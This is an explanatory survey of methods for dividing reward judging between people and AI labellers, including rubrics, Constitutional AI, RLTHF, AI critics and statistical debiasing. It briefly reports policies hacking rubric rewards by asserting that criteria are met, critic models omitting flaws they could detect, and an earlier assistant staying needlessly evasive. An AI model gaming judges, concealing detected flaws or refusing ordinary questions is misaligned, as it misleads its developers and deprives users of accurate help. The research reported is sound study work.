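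The researchers tested it on pairs of long factual answers, with errors inserted into one answer in each pair. GPT-4o with a simple prompt picked the accurate answer 63% of the time without the tools and 81% with them. Three human annotators averaged 77%, excluding ties. However, much of GPT-4o's improvement was possible without the tools. When a more elaborate prompt told it to write its own answer first, among other instructions, it scored 78% without them and 80% with them.

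Running code made a larger difference. On difficult programming problems, labellers given the same elaborate prompt chose the correct program only 38% of the time, well below chance, probably because GPT-4 had written the wrong programs and the labellers favoured its style. With the code interpreter, accuracy rose to 72%. Results on hard school mathematics were mixed, with accuracy around 56%, and the elaborate prompt without tools did better than any version with tools.

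Tools can also reduce accuracy. They lowered it by up to nine points on simple programming problems, where the labellers were already right more than 97% of the time without them. In nine of the 30 errors the researchers examined on general prompts, the system had used the wrong tool, such as a fact-checker when the right choice was a refusal. The researchers did not train a policy on the improved labels, so the study doesn't show how much those labels would improve a model's answers.

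### Rubrics

A rubric breaks the judgement into a list of criteria, each with a weight. An AI judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

An answer key is a rubric with one criterion. People or a language model can write a rubric's criteria, with or without a reference answer.

Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, compared several rewards by using each to train Qwen2.5-7B on 3,500 medical conversations. They tested the resulting models on 1,000 other conversations using HealthBench, for which physicians wrote the scoring criteria.

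| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall score, no reference | 23.9% |
| Judge's comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference | 35.9% |

The largest improvement came from giving the judge something specific to check. Once a model had a reference answer to work from, its rubrics were about as useful as those written by people. But the test favors this method, because HealthBench also scores answers by rubric, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing.

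One of the published rubrics shows how hard it is to choose weights. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The usual formula gives a full correction of 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends a cautious 150. An answer that applies the formula to the patient's data and recommends all 780 would score seven points, after gaining eight for its method and losing one for ignoring the risk. An answer that only says to give 150 would score five. With the weights that the researchers used to add up criteria in training, the safe answer would score higher, but only by 1.9 to 1.7. The researchers got their best results by showing the judge the rubric and letting it decide on an overall score.

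Several of the same researchers later found that rubric rewards can reproduce the Tencent problem in a new form. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models checked the criteria that the training judge had newly credited at each stage. With the weak judge on medical questions, all three rejected 39% of these credits early in training and 65% later. With the strong judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. The judges often accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, or read into an answer something it didn't say.

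The second problem, the rubric itself, remained even with a better judge. The researchers had the three leading models compare answers from before and after training with the strong judge. The three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher on completeness but 0.85 lower on factual correctness, 1.10 lower on relevance and 2.91 lower on conciseness.

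The weighting of the criteria may explain this. Criteria that rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, made up 90.2% of the total weight. Only 8.6% went to criteria that required the judge to verify a statement or penalised unwanted content. It is much easier to list what a good answer should include than all the ways it could go wrong. Gunjal and colleagues had already found that including criteria for common mistakes made no difference to their scores, perhaps because models are poor at anticipating which mistakes matter.

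No people compared the answers in this study, and newer AI judges tend to penalise padding, so they may have preferred the original model partly because its answers were shorter. But the number of incorrect claims also rose during training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar pattern with a medical model whose answers became four times as long. In one answer, the advice to seek emergency care appeared only after 2,000 characters. Two judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model, one in about two-thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all. But both preferred the trained model in dialogue and writing, so rubrics seem to do more harm where facts and priorities matter than where style matters.

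Policies can also learn to gain points by asserting that their answers are correct or meet the criteria, as *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes. The paper's remedy was to make the judge quote the passage that satisfied each criterion and to withhold the points if the passage was missing or was only a heading. The paper also reports that late in one training run, all eight answers to a prompt earned full marks in 41.2% of cases, so the rubric scores no longer showed which was best.

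Checks and rubrics can partly make up for each other's weaknesses. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work that combined automatic checks for closed questions with rubrics for open ones and got better results than with either alone. It also describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in mathematical solutions, which a check of the final answer would miss.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that the answers and rewards a developer sees during training are not, in general, enough to detect which accepted answers are wrong. They propose auditing some of the answers with an independent check of correctness and using the results to correct the reward. In their experiments, this reduced accepted errors and increased the share of correct answers.

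## Dividing the judging between people and AI

Reference answers and automatic checks cover only some prompts. For the rest, developers can divide the judging between people and AI. They can have people judge answers on some objectives and an AI labeller on others, have people relabel only the pairs of answers that seem hard for the AI labeller, or have a person judge while an AI model points out possible flaws.

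### People for helpfulness, AI for harmlessness

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues divided the judging by objective. People labelled which of two answers was more helpful, and an AI labeller decided which was less harmful. The researchers then trained a single reward model on both sets of labels.

They replaced the human harmlessness labels because crowdworkers in Anthropic's earlier work had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and the resulting assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions. After one objectionable request, it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. The researchers wanted an assistant that would refuse harmful requests but explain why.

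Anthropic's researchers also wanted the training objective to be easier to inspect and change. RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of human labels, and nobody can read them all and summarise what they teach. The researchers instead wrote about ten principles in plain language, called a "constitution", which they could revise without collecting new labels. They admitted they had chosen the principles in a fairly ad hoc way and thought a wider group should redevelop them.

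Training began with a model that RLHF had made helpful but not harmless. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. The researchers told it to identify what was harmful in its answer and then rewrite the answer. In the new version, the model called hacking an invasion of privacy and advised against it. The researchers fine-tuned the model on many such revisions. The fine-tuned model then gave two answers to each harmful prompt, and the AI labeller chose between them according to one of the principles. Human judgements of helpfulness shaped both the model that wrote the revisions and the final reward model.

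Crowdworkers found the resulting model less harmful than models trained on the earlier human labels, at a given level of helpfulness. But these crowdworkers were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, whereas the earlier labellers had rewarded evasion. Human labels collected under the new instructions might also have produced some of the improvement. Bai and colleagues also note that they could have mixed human and AI labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, but used only AI labels for harmlessness to show that it was possible.

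Later evidence suggests that it was sensible to have AI label harmlessness. In Google's experiment, AI labels led to more harmless answers than human labels did, and the judges tested by Cao and colleagues agreed about harm much more often than about correctness. However, under this division, whoever judges helpfulness must also judge correctness.

*GLM-4.5* (2025), the technical report on an open-weight Chinese model, describes a division that deals with this more directly. The model's developers combined automatic rules for their precision, human feedback for its nuanced judgement, and AI feedback because it is easy to scale up.

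### What developers now disclose

Anthropic (2026) publishes a short summary of each Claude model on its Transparency Hub. Over 18 months, the descriptions of training have become less specific.

| Model | Released | Feedback mentioned in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Human feedback and Constitutional AI |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | Human and AI feedback |
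| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Human and AI feedback |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Human and AI feedback |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | AI feedback |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | Neither |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | Neither |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | Neither |

The summaries for the last three models mention only "substantial post-training" meant to align the model's behaviour with the values in Claude's constitution. Until February 2026, the lists of training data also included data from labelling services and paid contractors, but the later lists refer more generally to public and private datasets and synthetic data.

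These changes don't show that Anthropic stopped using human labels. The summary for Sonnet 4.6 lists its methods after the word "including", so the list may be incomplete, and private datasets could contain human labels. Even the more detailed summaries don't state which objectives people judged or how many labels they gave. Liu and colleagues write that many systems still use some human supervision to anchor quality, but these summaries don't give enough information to confirm this for recent Claude models.

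### Simply mixing the labels

The simplest way to combine human and AI labels for the same objective is to train one reward model on both. Lee and colleagues tried this with summaries of Reddit posts, and it did not help. Human raters preferred the resulting policy's summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time, compared with 74% for a policy trained with human labels alone. Adjusted for length, the figures were 61% and 67%. When raters compared the two policies directly, the one trained on mixed labels won 48% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant.

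A benefit from combining human and AI labels was hard to show on summaries, because either kind alone had produced equally good policies. Lee and colleagues suggested two other arrangements but did not test them. Developers could train a policy on AI labels first and then collect human labels on its answers, or use far more AI labels than human ones.

Adding a few human labels at random to a large set of AI labels improves accuracy only slightly, because most of the human work goes to pairs the AI labelled correctly. If the AI labeller is right about 75% of pairs and people relabel a random 6%, three-quarters of the pairs they relabel were already right. They correct only 1.5% of the labels in the dataset, which raises its accuracy to 76.5%.

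### Sending people the doubtful pairs

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), mainly at Microsoft, tried to find the wrong labels before asking people for help. Their method, RLTHF (reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback), relies on a reward model's tendency to learn the patterns that most labels follow. A label that breaks those patterns is more likely to be wrong.

An AI labeller first labels every pair, and the researchers train a reward model on the results. For each pair they then calculate

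margin = r(answer the label prefers) − r(answer the label rejects)

A margin of 2 means the reward model gives the label a probability of 88%. A margin of −2 means it gives the label a probability of only 12%, even though it was trained on that label. The researchers sort all the pairs from highest to lowest margin and plot the margins as a curve, which has two sharp bends.

The *elbow* is the bend near the high end. Above it, the reward model strongly agrees with the labels, and most of them are right. The *knee* is the bend near the low end, where the labels become much less reliable. The *reflection point* is the elbow's margin with the sign reversed, so if the elbow is at 2, the reflection point is at −2. There the reward model disagrees with the label as strongly as it agrees at the elbow.

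The next table shows what happens to each group of pairs, with invented values for the three points.

| Margin | Position on the curve | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Above 2 | Before the elbow | Keep the AI label |
| 0.3 to 2 | Between elbow and knee | Keep some of the AI labels |
| −2 to 0.3 | Between knee and reflection point | People relabel, starting from −2, as far as the budget allows |
| Below −2 | Beyond the reflection point | Reverse the label without asking anyone |

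The researchers then train a new reward model on the human labels and the AI labels they have kept. Two settings control this mixture. The *back-off ratio* determines how far above the knee a pair must be for its AI label to be kept. A high ratio removes more wrong labels but leaves the reward model with less varied data. The *amplification ratio* is the number of times each human label appears in the training set. It is normally four, to keep the much larger number of AI labels from outweighing the human ones.

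The new reward model produces a new curve, and people label another batch from its doubtful end. The researchers recommend starting with high ratios and lowering them as the labels improve. In their runs, they lowered the back-off ratio from 60% in the early rounds to 10% in the later ones.

To save more human work, they ran this process on a random quarter of the dataset and had the final reward model label the rest. HH-RLHF has 161,000 training pairs, so a budget of 6% is about 9,700 human labels. These all went to the sampled quarter, where people labelled about one pair in four.

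### The results, and which steps mattered

Xu and colleagues tested the method on HH-RLHF and on TL;DR, OpenAI's preference labels for summaries of Reddit posts. They used GPT-4o as the AI labeller. They then trained a small policy on the improved labels with DPO and compared its answers with the starting model's.

| | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of GPT-4o's preferences | 74.7% | 78.8% |
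| Accuracy of the RLTHF reward model | 89.6% | 88.0% |
| Human labels used, as a share of the dataset | 6% | 7% |
| Win rate, AI labels only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Win rate, AI labels plus random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| Win rate, RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Win rate, all human labels | 55.7% | 60.2% |

On HH-RLHF, the method increased accuracy 15.9 times as much per human label as having people relabel random pairs, and on TL;DR, 5.3 times as much. It also made up for a weaker AI labeller. GPT-4o mini started 2.6 points behind GPT-4o on HH-RLHF and 5.6 points behind on TL;DR, but the gap had almost disappeared once people had labelled 10% of the pairs.

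The researchers also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. This test used GPT-4o mini's labels, and people labelled 5% of the dataset over five rounds.

| Version | HH-RLHF, start | HH-RLHF, round 5 | TL;DR, start | TL;DR, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human labels | 75.0% | 75.7% | 74.7% | 75.2% |
| Human labels, but no amplification or back-off | 75.0% | 75.8% | 74.7% | 76.0% |
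| Full method | 75.0% | 87.7% | 74.7% | 83.7% |

Without human labels, the reward model could not improve much by cleaning its own training data. Adding the human labels also made almost no difference when the researchers switched off both amplification and back-off, because the corrected labels were too few to outweigh the wrong AI labels left in the training set. A developer therefore has to decide which AI labels to discard, as well as choose the right pairs for people to label.

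Labelling in rounds helped too. After four rounds, accuracy was up to 4.2 points higher than when people labelled the same number of pairs all at once. Smaller batches brought no clear further benefit, so the researchers recommend using only a few rounds.

### Nobody labelled anything

The researchers collected no new human labels for these experiments. When the method required a human label, they took it from an existing dataset whose labels they had already altered. They had trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then reversed every label that didn't match the model's prediction. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in TL;DR. Every experiment treated the resulting labels as the correct answers.

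RLTHF altered the original labels because HH-RLHF and TL;DR both contain many careless or inconsistent ones, and wrong human labels tend to end up at the doubtful end of the curve, where RLTHF looks for pairs to relabel. Policies trained on the altered labels also did better than policies trained on the originals, with win rates rising from 51.0% to 55.7% on HH-RLHF and from 59.4% to 60.2% on TL;DR.

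But the change makes the test easier in two ways. The simulated annotators make no mistakes, whereas real ones might be least reliable on the doubtful pairs that RLTHF sends them. And because a reward model had already approved or reversed every label, the labels follow patterns that another reward model can learn. Accuracy of around 90% would be hard to reach on the original HH-RLHF labels, since annotators agree with each other only about 63% of the time. The claim that RLTHF matches full human labelling with 6% of the work also depends on a standard built from all the human labels.

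The 55.7% in the results table for "all human labels" is for the altered labels. With the labels people actually gave, the policy won only 51.0% of its comparisons on HH-RLHF, compared with 49.2% for GPT-4o's labels. So neither set of labels improved the policy much on this dataset, and RLTHF's advantage may come as much from making the labels consistent as from bringing them closer to human judgment.

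Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not people, judged the final policies. Xu and colleagues chose it because GPT-4o had provided the labels and might have favoured a policy trained on its own preferences. They also told Claude to favour concise answers, an instruction GPT-4o did not have when it labelled HH-RLHF. If GPT-4o's labels taught the policy to write longer answers, the instruction to Claude would have lowered the policy's win rate.

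With 4,000 test prompts per dataset, the standard error of each win rate is about 0.8 points, so RLTHF's 2.4-point lead over full human labeling on HH-RLHF is unlikely to come from the choice of prompts alone. A second training run could still have given a different result. The study reports only win rates for the policies, which don't show whether more of their answers were satisfactory.

### When the AI labeller is confidently wrong

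RLTHF looks for errors where the reward model's predictions differ from the labels. It will miss errors that the AI labeller makes consistently, because the reward model learns them and its predictions then match the labels.

Suppose an AI labeller nearly always prefers the more detailed answer to a multiple-choice question, whether or not it is correct. The reward model then learns to reward detail. A label favouring a detailed wrong answer over a plain correct one gets a high margin, so it lands above the elbow and stays in the training set. When the labeller occasionally prefers the plain correct answer, that label gets a strongly negative margin and may fall beyond the reflection point, where RLTHF reverses it without human review. The method would then remove some of the few labels that contradict the bias.

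The labels at Tencent had this kind of problem, so many of the wrong ones must have looked entirely normal to the reward model.

As a safeguard, Xu and colleagues have people check a sample of the highest-margin pairs before the first round. If people often disagree with the labels, the developers revise the labelling instructions. The sample is less than 0.1% of the data, or at most about 160 pairs for HH-RLHF. That is enough to reveal a labeller that gets the whole task wrong, but probably not one that fails on a particular type of prompt. If 5% of the confident labels were wrong, all of them on multiple-choice questions, people would find about eight errors among 160 pairs. They would agree with the other 95% of the labels, so the developers might see no reason to revise the instructions.

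Human labels on the doubtful pairs could still correct some confident errors. If people repeatedly choose plain, correct answers there, the reward model may learn to score correct answers higher, and the margins of similar pairs elsewhere will fall. Something like this probably happened on HH-RLHF and TL;DR, where accuracy rose well beyond the pairs people had labelled. But the initial AI labels on those datasets were right about three-quarters of the time, and the method assumes that the labeller has at least a rough understanding of the task. The paper doesn't test the method on prompts where the AI labels are no better than chance.

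As a simple precaution, developers could spend part of the human labelling budget on random pairs from every type of prompt, including pairs on which the AI labeller and the reward model agree. They also need human labels on a random sample of pairs to correct AI labels statistically.

### Judging with an AI critic

People can also miss errors. In the study by Wen and colleagues, for example, readers accepted convincing wrong answers. An AI critic might help by pointing out flaws for a person to verify. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), using models much weaker than today's.

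The task was to summarise one aspect of a text. In one example, a narrator describes a quiet king who does all the work himself, and only the last words reveal that he is "Minecraft Steve". A summary of the story's setting described a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the summary should mention that the setting is a video game, which a reader can confirm in seconds from the end of the story.

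The researchers trained a model on their labellers' critiques of summaries. They then asked labellers to find as many flaws as they could in other summaries, either alone or with up to eight of the model's critiques. The labellers with critiques found about 50% more flaws. They found flaws in 78% of the model-written summaries, compared with 54% without help, and lowered their average rating of those summaries from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

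People might have found more flaws with AI help simply because they accepted bad criticism. To test this, the researchers had some labellers write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw that was hard to detect. Other labellers found the planted flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with it, which is still less than half. The labellers who wrote the misleading summaries considered 73% of the unassisted criticisms valid and 71% of the assisted ones, so the extra criticisms were about as good as the rest.

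The benefit was less clear for the kind of judgement that RLHF uses. In an earlier experiment, labellers compared two answers with or without critiques, and the researchers measured accuracy against the combined judgement of five people. Critiques written by people made the labellers significantly more accurate, but the model's critiques brought only small gains that could have been due to chance. Critiques did make the comparisons faster. The team stopped this line of work because detecting an effect took so much labelling.

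One obstacle was that the models did not report every flaw they could detect. Saunders and colleagues compared how well models recognised poor answers with how well they explained what was wrong, and found no clear sign that the gap closed as models got larger. Mukherjee and Sitaram later used probes and found something similar in AI judges. A critique that leaves out a flaw can also make a person less likely to look for it. The labellers relied heavily on the model, editing only 15% of the critiques they adopted.

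Critics are well suited to code because, as Saunders and colleagues point out, verifying a bug is easier than finding one. Researchers have since applied critics to code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024), for example, used human supervision to improve the critiques that models write. A person can often confirm a reported bug by running the program, but can't test a disputed reading of a poem in a similar way.

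### Learning from an expert's written comments

An expert's explanation of a judgement contains much more information than a preference label. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, studied how to use such explanations when experts can judge the answers well but have time for only a few. A small model scores the policy's answers during training. The researchers periodically collect an expert's comments and scores on new answers, use them to improve the small model's grading, then continue training. In some versions, they also check regularly whether the expert's scores have started to fall, which would indicate overoptimisation.

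They tried this on two tasks without a checkable answer. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments for AI alignment research. In both cases, the grader was a copy of the model being trained. The expert was a larger model, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans.

As an upper limit, the researchers trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, using about 100,000 evaluations. This raised the expert's average score by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for plans. They then measured how much of this improvement each cheaper method achieved:

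gap recovered = (score reached − starting score) / (best score − starting score)

| How the small model learned to grade | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| No expert feedback | 8% | 39% |
| A rubric based on expert feedback | 35%, with 50 times fewer evaluations | 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on less expert feedback | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
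| Fine-tuning on more expert feedback | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

Turning the expert's comments into a rubric helped with stories but not with research plans, where the small model did slightly better without one. Fine-tuning the small model on the comments worked much better on both tasks.

The written comments were essential to this. When the researchers trained the small model only to predict the expert's scores, overoptimisation set in within 200 steps each time, even after they had updated the grader. When they gave the small model the comments without the scores, it learned as well as with both. A score shows that one story is better than another, but the comments can also explain whether the plot or the prose made the difference.

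Ye and Benton also tested two ways of choosing which answers the expert sees. One selected answers on which the small model's own scores varied most, and the other selected answers on which the model disagreed most with the expert. Neither worked better than choosing at random. This doesn't refute RLTHF, because each grading prompt included only five to ten evaluations, while RLTHF used thousands of human labels. But it shows that a plausible rule for picking informative cases can fail, so developers should compare any such rule with random selection.

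The study's main limitation is that its expert was a language model, Opus, which both supplied the feedback and judged the results. The study therefore measured how well a small model could learn Opus's preferences. Human experts may be less consistent and may disagree with each other, and they are slower. Even with 20 times fewer evaluations, the story task needed roughly 5,000, which would take a person more than 800 hours at ten minutes each. Another limitation is that the researchers ran each method only once or twice.

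*EnGRICH* (2026) describes a reward model that learns from comments written by people. Its training data contains 60,000 comparisons, 12,000 of which come with human critiques from HelpSteer3. Another language model, Qwen3.7-Max, converts these critiques into rubrics that the reward model learns from. This makes free-form comments usable at scale, but if Qwen3.7-Max misinterprets a critique, the reward model will learn the error.

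## Correcting AI labels with a small human sample

A developer with only a few hundred human labels can use them to measure an AI labeller's bias, then subtract that bias from the rest of its labels.

Suppose an AI labeller compares models A and B on 10,000 pairs of answers and prefers A in 60% of them. People label a random 500 of these pairs. In this sample, the AI labeller prefers A in 62% of pairs and people prefer A in 52%. The estimated bias towards A is therefore 10 points, and the corrected win rate is

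60% − (62% − 52%) = 50%

The human labels alone would have given 52%. But the AI labeller chose A slightly more often in the sample than in the full set, which suggests that the sample happened to favour A. The correction adjusts for this.

Survey statisticians published this formula, the difference estimator, in 1976. Machine learning researchers call it prediction-powered inference, a name introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023). *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the two methods use the same formula to estimate an average. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) points out that the newer work mostly applies the idea to other quantities, such as regression coefficients. If people correctly label a random sample, the corrected average is right in expectation, however poor the AI labels are.

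### Why adding human labels to the pool is not enough

The simpler method of replacing the AI labels on the 500 pairs with the human ones leaves nearly all of the bias. The AI labeller chose A in 310 of those pairs and people chose it in 260, so the total for A falls from 6,000 to 5,950, or 59.5%. Mozer gives the general rule that if people label a fraction f of the data, this method leaves 1 − f of the bias, which is 95% here. Replacement changes only the 500 pairs that people labelled, whereas the correction also uses their labels to estimate the error in the other 9,500.

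Removing the bias doesn't make the AI labels very informative, though. The standard error of the corrected win rate depends mainly on how often the AI labeller and people disagree. In this example, it is 1.6 points if they disagree on 14% of pairs and 2.4 points if they disagree on 30%. An estimate from the 500 human labels alone has a standard error of 2.2 points, so at 30% disagreement the developer would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the AI labels.

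A refined version, PPI++, avoids this by using the AI labels only as far as they help:

corrected win rate = 52% + λ × (60% − 62%)

The factor λ is close to 1 when the AI labels predict human ones well and close to 0 when they don't. With the best λ, the 10,000 AI labels are worth about 500 extra human labels if 14% of them disagree with human labels, but only about 90 if 30% do. In the RLTHF experiments, 21% to 25% of GPT-4o's labels were wrong, which is between these two cases.

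Applying one correction to all the data can also mislead if the AI judge's bias differs between the models being compared. Suppose people find 63% of a starting model's answers satisfactory and 58% of a trained model's, much as at Tencent. An AI judge that favors detailed answers rates 68% and 73% satisfactory, which is 5 and 15 points too high. A correction averaged over both models subtracts 10 points from each, giving 58% and 63%. The trained model then appears better than the starting model when people judged it worse, and collecting more human labels would not change that. Mozer's remedy is to estimate the bias separately for each group. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) likewise warns that a correction may not suit all the models equally well.

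### Correcting the training loss

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same subtraction to training. Their Debiased DPO corrects the loss instead of a win rate:

corrected loss = average loss on the AI-labelled pairs − average of w × (loss with the AI label − loss with the human label)

The second average covers the human-labelled pairs, which the AI labeller must also label. The weight w adjusts for differences between the two sets of answers.

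A pair on which the AI labeller and the person agree adds nothing to the correction. Suppose the AI labeller chooses A and the person chooses B, and let m be the reward that the policy implicitly gives A minus the reward it gives B. The loss is −log σ(m) with the AI label and −log σ(−m) with the human label. The first minus the second is −m, so subtracting this difference with weight w adds w × m to the corrected loss. Training to reduce this term lowers m, which makes B more probable relative to A.

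In ordinary DPO, this push fades once the policy ranks a pair correctly, but here it stays equally strong. A policy could therefore keep reducing the loss by memorising the human choices on a few hundred disputed pairs. The method's theory rules this out by assuming that rewards stay within fixed limits. In practice, developers would have to stop training before this happens and test on separate human labels.

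### When the answers come from different models

Human labels often come from an existing dataset, whose answers may differ from those that the AI labeller judged. Suppose the AI labeller has a 20-point bias on pairs that include a very long answer and none on other pairs. If such pairs make up half of the AI-labelled data but a fifth of the human-labelled data, the average bias in the AI-labelled data is 10 points, but the estimate from the human sample is 4.

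Weighting the human-labelled pairs fixes this. Each pair's weight is its kind's share of the AI-labelled data divided by its kind's share of the human sample. Pairs with a long answer get a weight of 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5, and the others get 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. The estimated bias is then 0.2 × 2.5 × 20, which gives the correct 10 points.

Xia and colleagues calculate the weight from the probabilities of the individual answers:

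w = (p(A) / q(A)) × (p(B) / q(B))

Here p is an answer's probability under the model that wrote the AI-labelled answers, and q is its probability under the source of the human-labelled answers. These probabilities are often unknown, so the researchers train a classifier to tell the two sources apart and estimate the ratios from its output. If people label a random sample of the pairs that the AI labelled, every weight is 1 and the classifier is unnecessary.

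Large weights make the correction noisy, because a few pairs then decide most of it. A standard measure of the loss is

effective number of labels = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

In the example, the 500 human labels are as informative as 320 equally weighted ones. If ten pairs had a weight of 25 each and the other 490 shared the remaining half of the total weight, the 500 labels would be as informative as only about 40. Developers can cap the weights to reduce the noise, but this leaves some of the bias.

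### DIPO and its guarantee

Debiased DPO relies on the Bradley-Terry formula to connect rewards with preferences, but the paper's second method, Debiased Identity Preference Optimization (DIPO), does not. At each training step, the current policy and the starting model answer a new batch of prompts, and the AI labeller estimates how often people would prefer the policy's answers. DIPO subtracts the bias found on the human-labelled pairs, as in the calculation with 60% and 50%, and adjusts the policy to raise the corrected win rate minus a KL penalty. It has to recalculate the weights as the policy changes.

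Xia and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy and large samples, a version of this estimate is as precise as any well-behaved estimator can be. The proof requires far more AI-labelled data than human-labelled data, and the AI labeller's probabilities must approach the human ones as the data grows. If the labeller stays biased, the correction can still remove the bias from the estimate, but the best possible precision is not guaranteed.

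The guarantee also covers only evaluating a policy, not searching for a better one. For training, the researchers prove a separate limit on how far the final policy can fall short of the best available. That limit includes the shortfall from imperfect optimisation, which they don't assume more training will eliminate.

### Tests with deliberately biased labels

The researchers tested both methods on continuing film reviews in a positive tone, summarising Reddit posts and answering single requests from HH-RLHF. They gave each AI labeller a known bias. The review labeller favoured the first answer, the summary labeller favoured longer summaries, and the dialogue labeller favoured answers to which it assigned a higher probability. The AI labels matched the target labels 63.0%, 63.1% and 67.1% of the time, respectively.

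No people labelled data for these tests. Claude Haiku 5.5 stood in for human labellers on summaries and dialogue, and a sentiment model did so on reviews, with 20% of the data getting these "clean" labels by default. The same models then judged the trained policies, with GPT-6 Luna as a second judge for summaries and dialogue. The table gives win rates against the starting model for reviews, and against answers from the original datasets for the other tasks. IPO is the method that DIPO corrects, and DIPO+ adds a term based on the clean labels alone.

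| Method | Reviews | Summaries, Haiku | Summaries, GPT | Dialogue, Haiku | Dialogue, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, mixed labels | 83.1% | 71.8% | 71.9% | 57.0% | 53.8% |
| Debiased DPO | 86.8% | 74.6% | 74.1% | 59.7% | 55.4% |
| DPO, all clean labels | 89.9% | 81.6% | 77.2% | 64.5% | 58.9% |
| IPO, mixed labels | 70.2% | 65.6% | 67.7% | 58.8% | 54.7% |
| DIPO | 73.5% | 69.8% | 67.0% | 60.6% | 57.1% |
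| DIPO+ | 86.8% | 75.8% | 72.2% | 62.7% | 57.6% |
| IPO, all clean labels | 89.5% | 78.3% | 77.2% | 63.6% | 59.1% |

Debiased DPO beat the simple mixture every time, but it closed only 29% to 55% of the gap to training entirely on clean labels. The gains on reviews and summaries are much larger than the noise from the choice of test prompts. The gains on dialogue are less certain, especially the 1.6-point gain under GPT-6 Luna. All the figures come from single training runs.

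DIPO+ improved much more than DIPO, but part of that may come from weaker regularisation. The researchers explain that the extra term has the same effect as halving the KL penalty, so the policy was freer to move away from the starting model.

The weights made little difference. On summaries, with Haiku as the judge, Debiased DPO won 74.0% of comparisons when the researchers set every weight to 1 and 74.6% when they estimated the weights. For DIPO, they also capped the weights between 0.8 and 1.25, and a slightly wider range lowered the win rate. The theory assumes uncapped weights, so it doesn't strictly describe the version they tested.

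With clean labels on 5% of the summary prompts (about 740), Debiased DPO still led the mixture by 2.4 points under Haiku, but by 0.4 under GPT-6 Luna. More clean labels did not always help DIPO. With clean labels on 30% of the prompts, its win rate under GPT-6 Luna fell to 63.5%, five points below the mixture's.

The main comparisons don't include a policy trained on the clean 20% alone, so they don't show whether using the biased AI labels, corrected or not, is better than discarding them. They show only that correcting those labels is better than mixing them in uncorrected.

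### The same correction for image models

*Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) did include that comparison. Its method, DeDPO, trains image generators on pairs of pictures with essentially the same corrected loss. DeDPO needs no density-ratio weights because people label a random part of the same pool.

The paper shows that the correction amounts to changing the labels. Write 1 for a preference for the first picture and 0 for the second. The training target for a human-labelled pair is then

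target = AI label + (all pairs / human-labelled pairs) × (human label − AI label)

If people label a quarter of the pairs and give a 0 to one that the AI labeled 1, the target for that pair is 1 + 4 × (0 − 1) = −3, whereas simply replacing the AI label would make it 0. The lower target offsets similar errors on the pairs with only AI labels, which outnumber the human-labeled pairs three to one. In the experiments, the researchers put equal numbers of both kinds of pair in each batch, which reduced the multiplier to two.

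The experiment used 1,250 human labels and 3,750 labels from Qwen2.5-VL, a model that can read images. The results below are scores from PickScore, an automatic measure of human preference.

| Training labels | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI, mixed | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| The same labels with DeDPO | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 |

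Mixing in the AI labels without correction had almost no effect on one model and slightly harmed the other. With the correction, the same labels produced about as much improvement as 5,000 human labels. On a second dataset, the AI labels agreed with people 93% of the time instead of 83%, so there was less bias to remove and the correction helped little.

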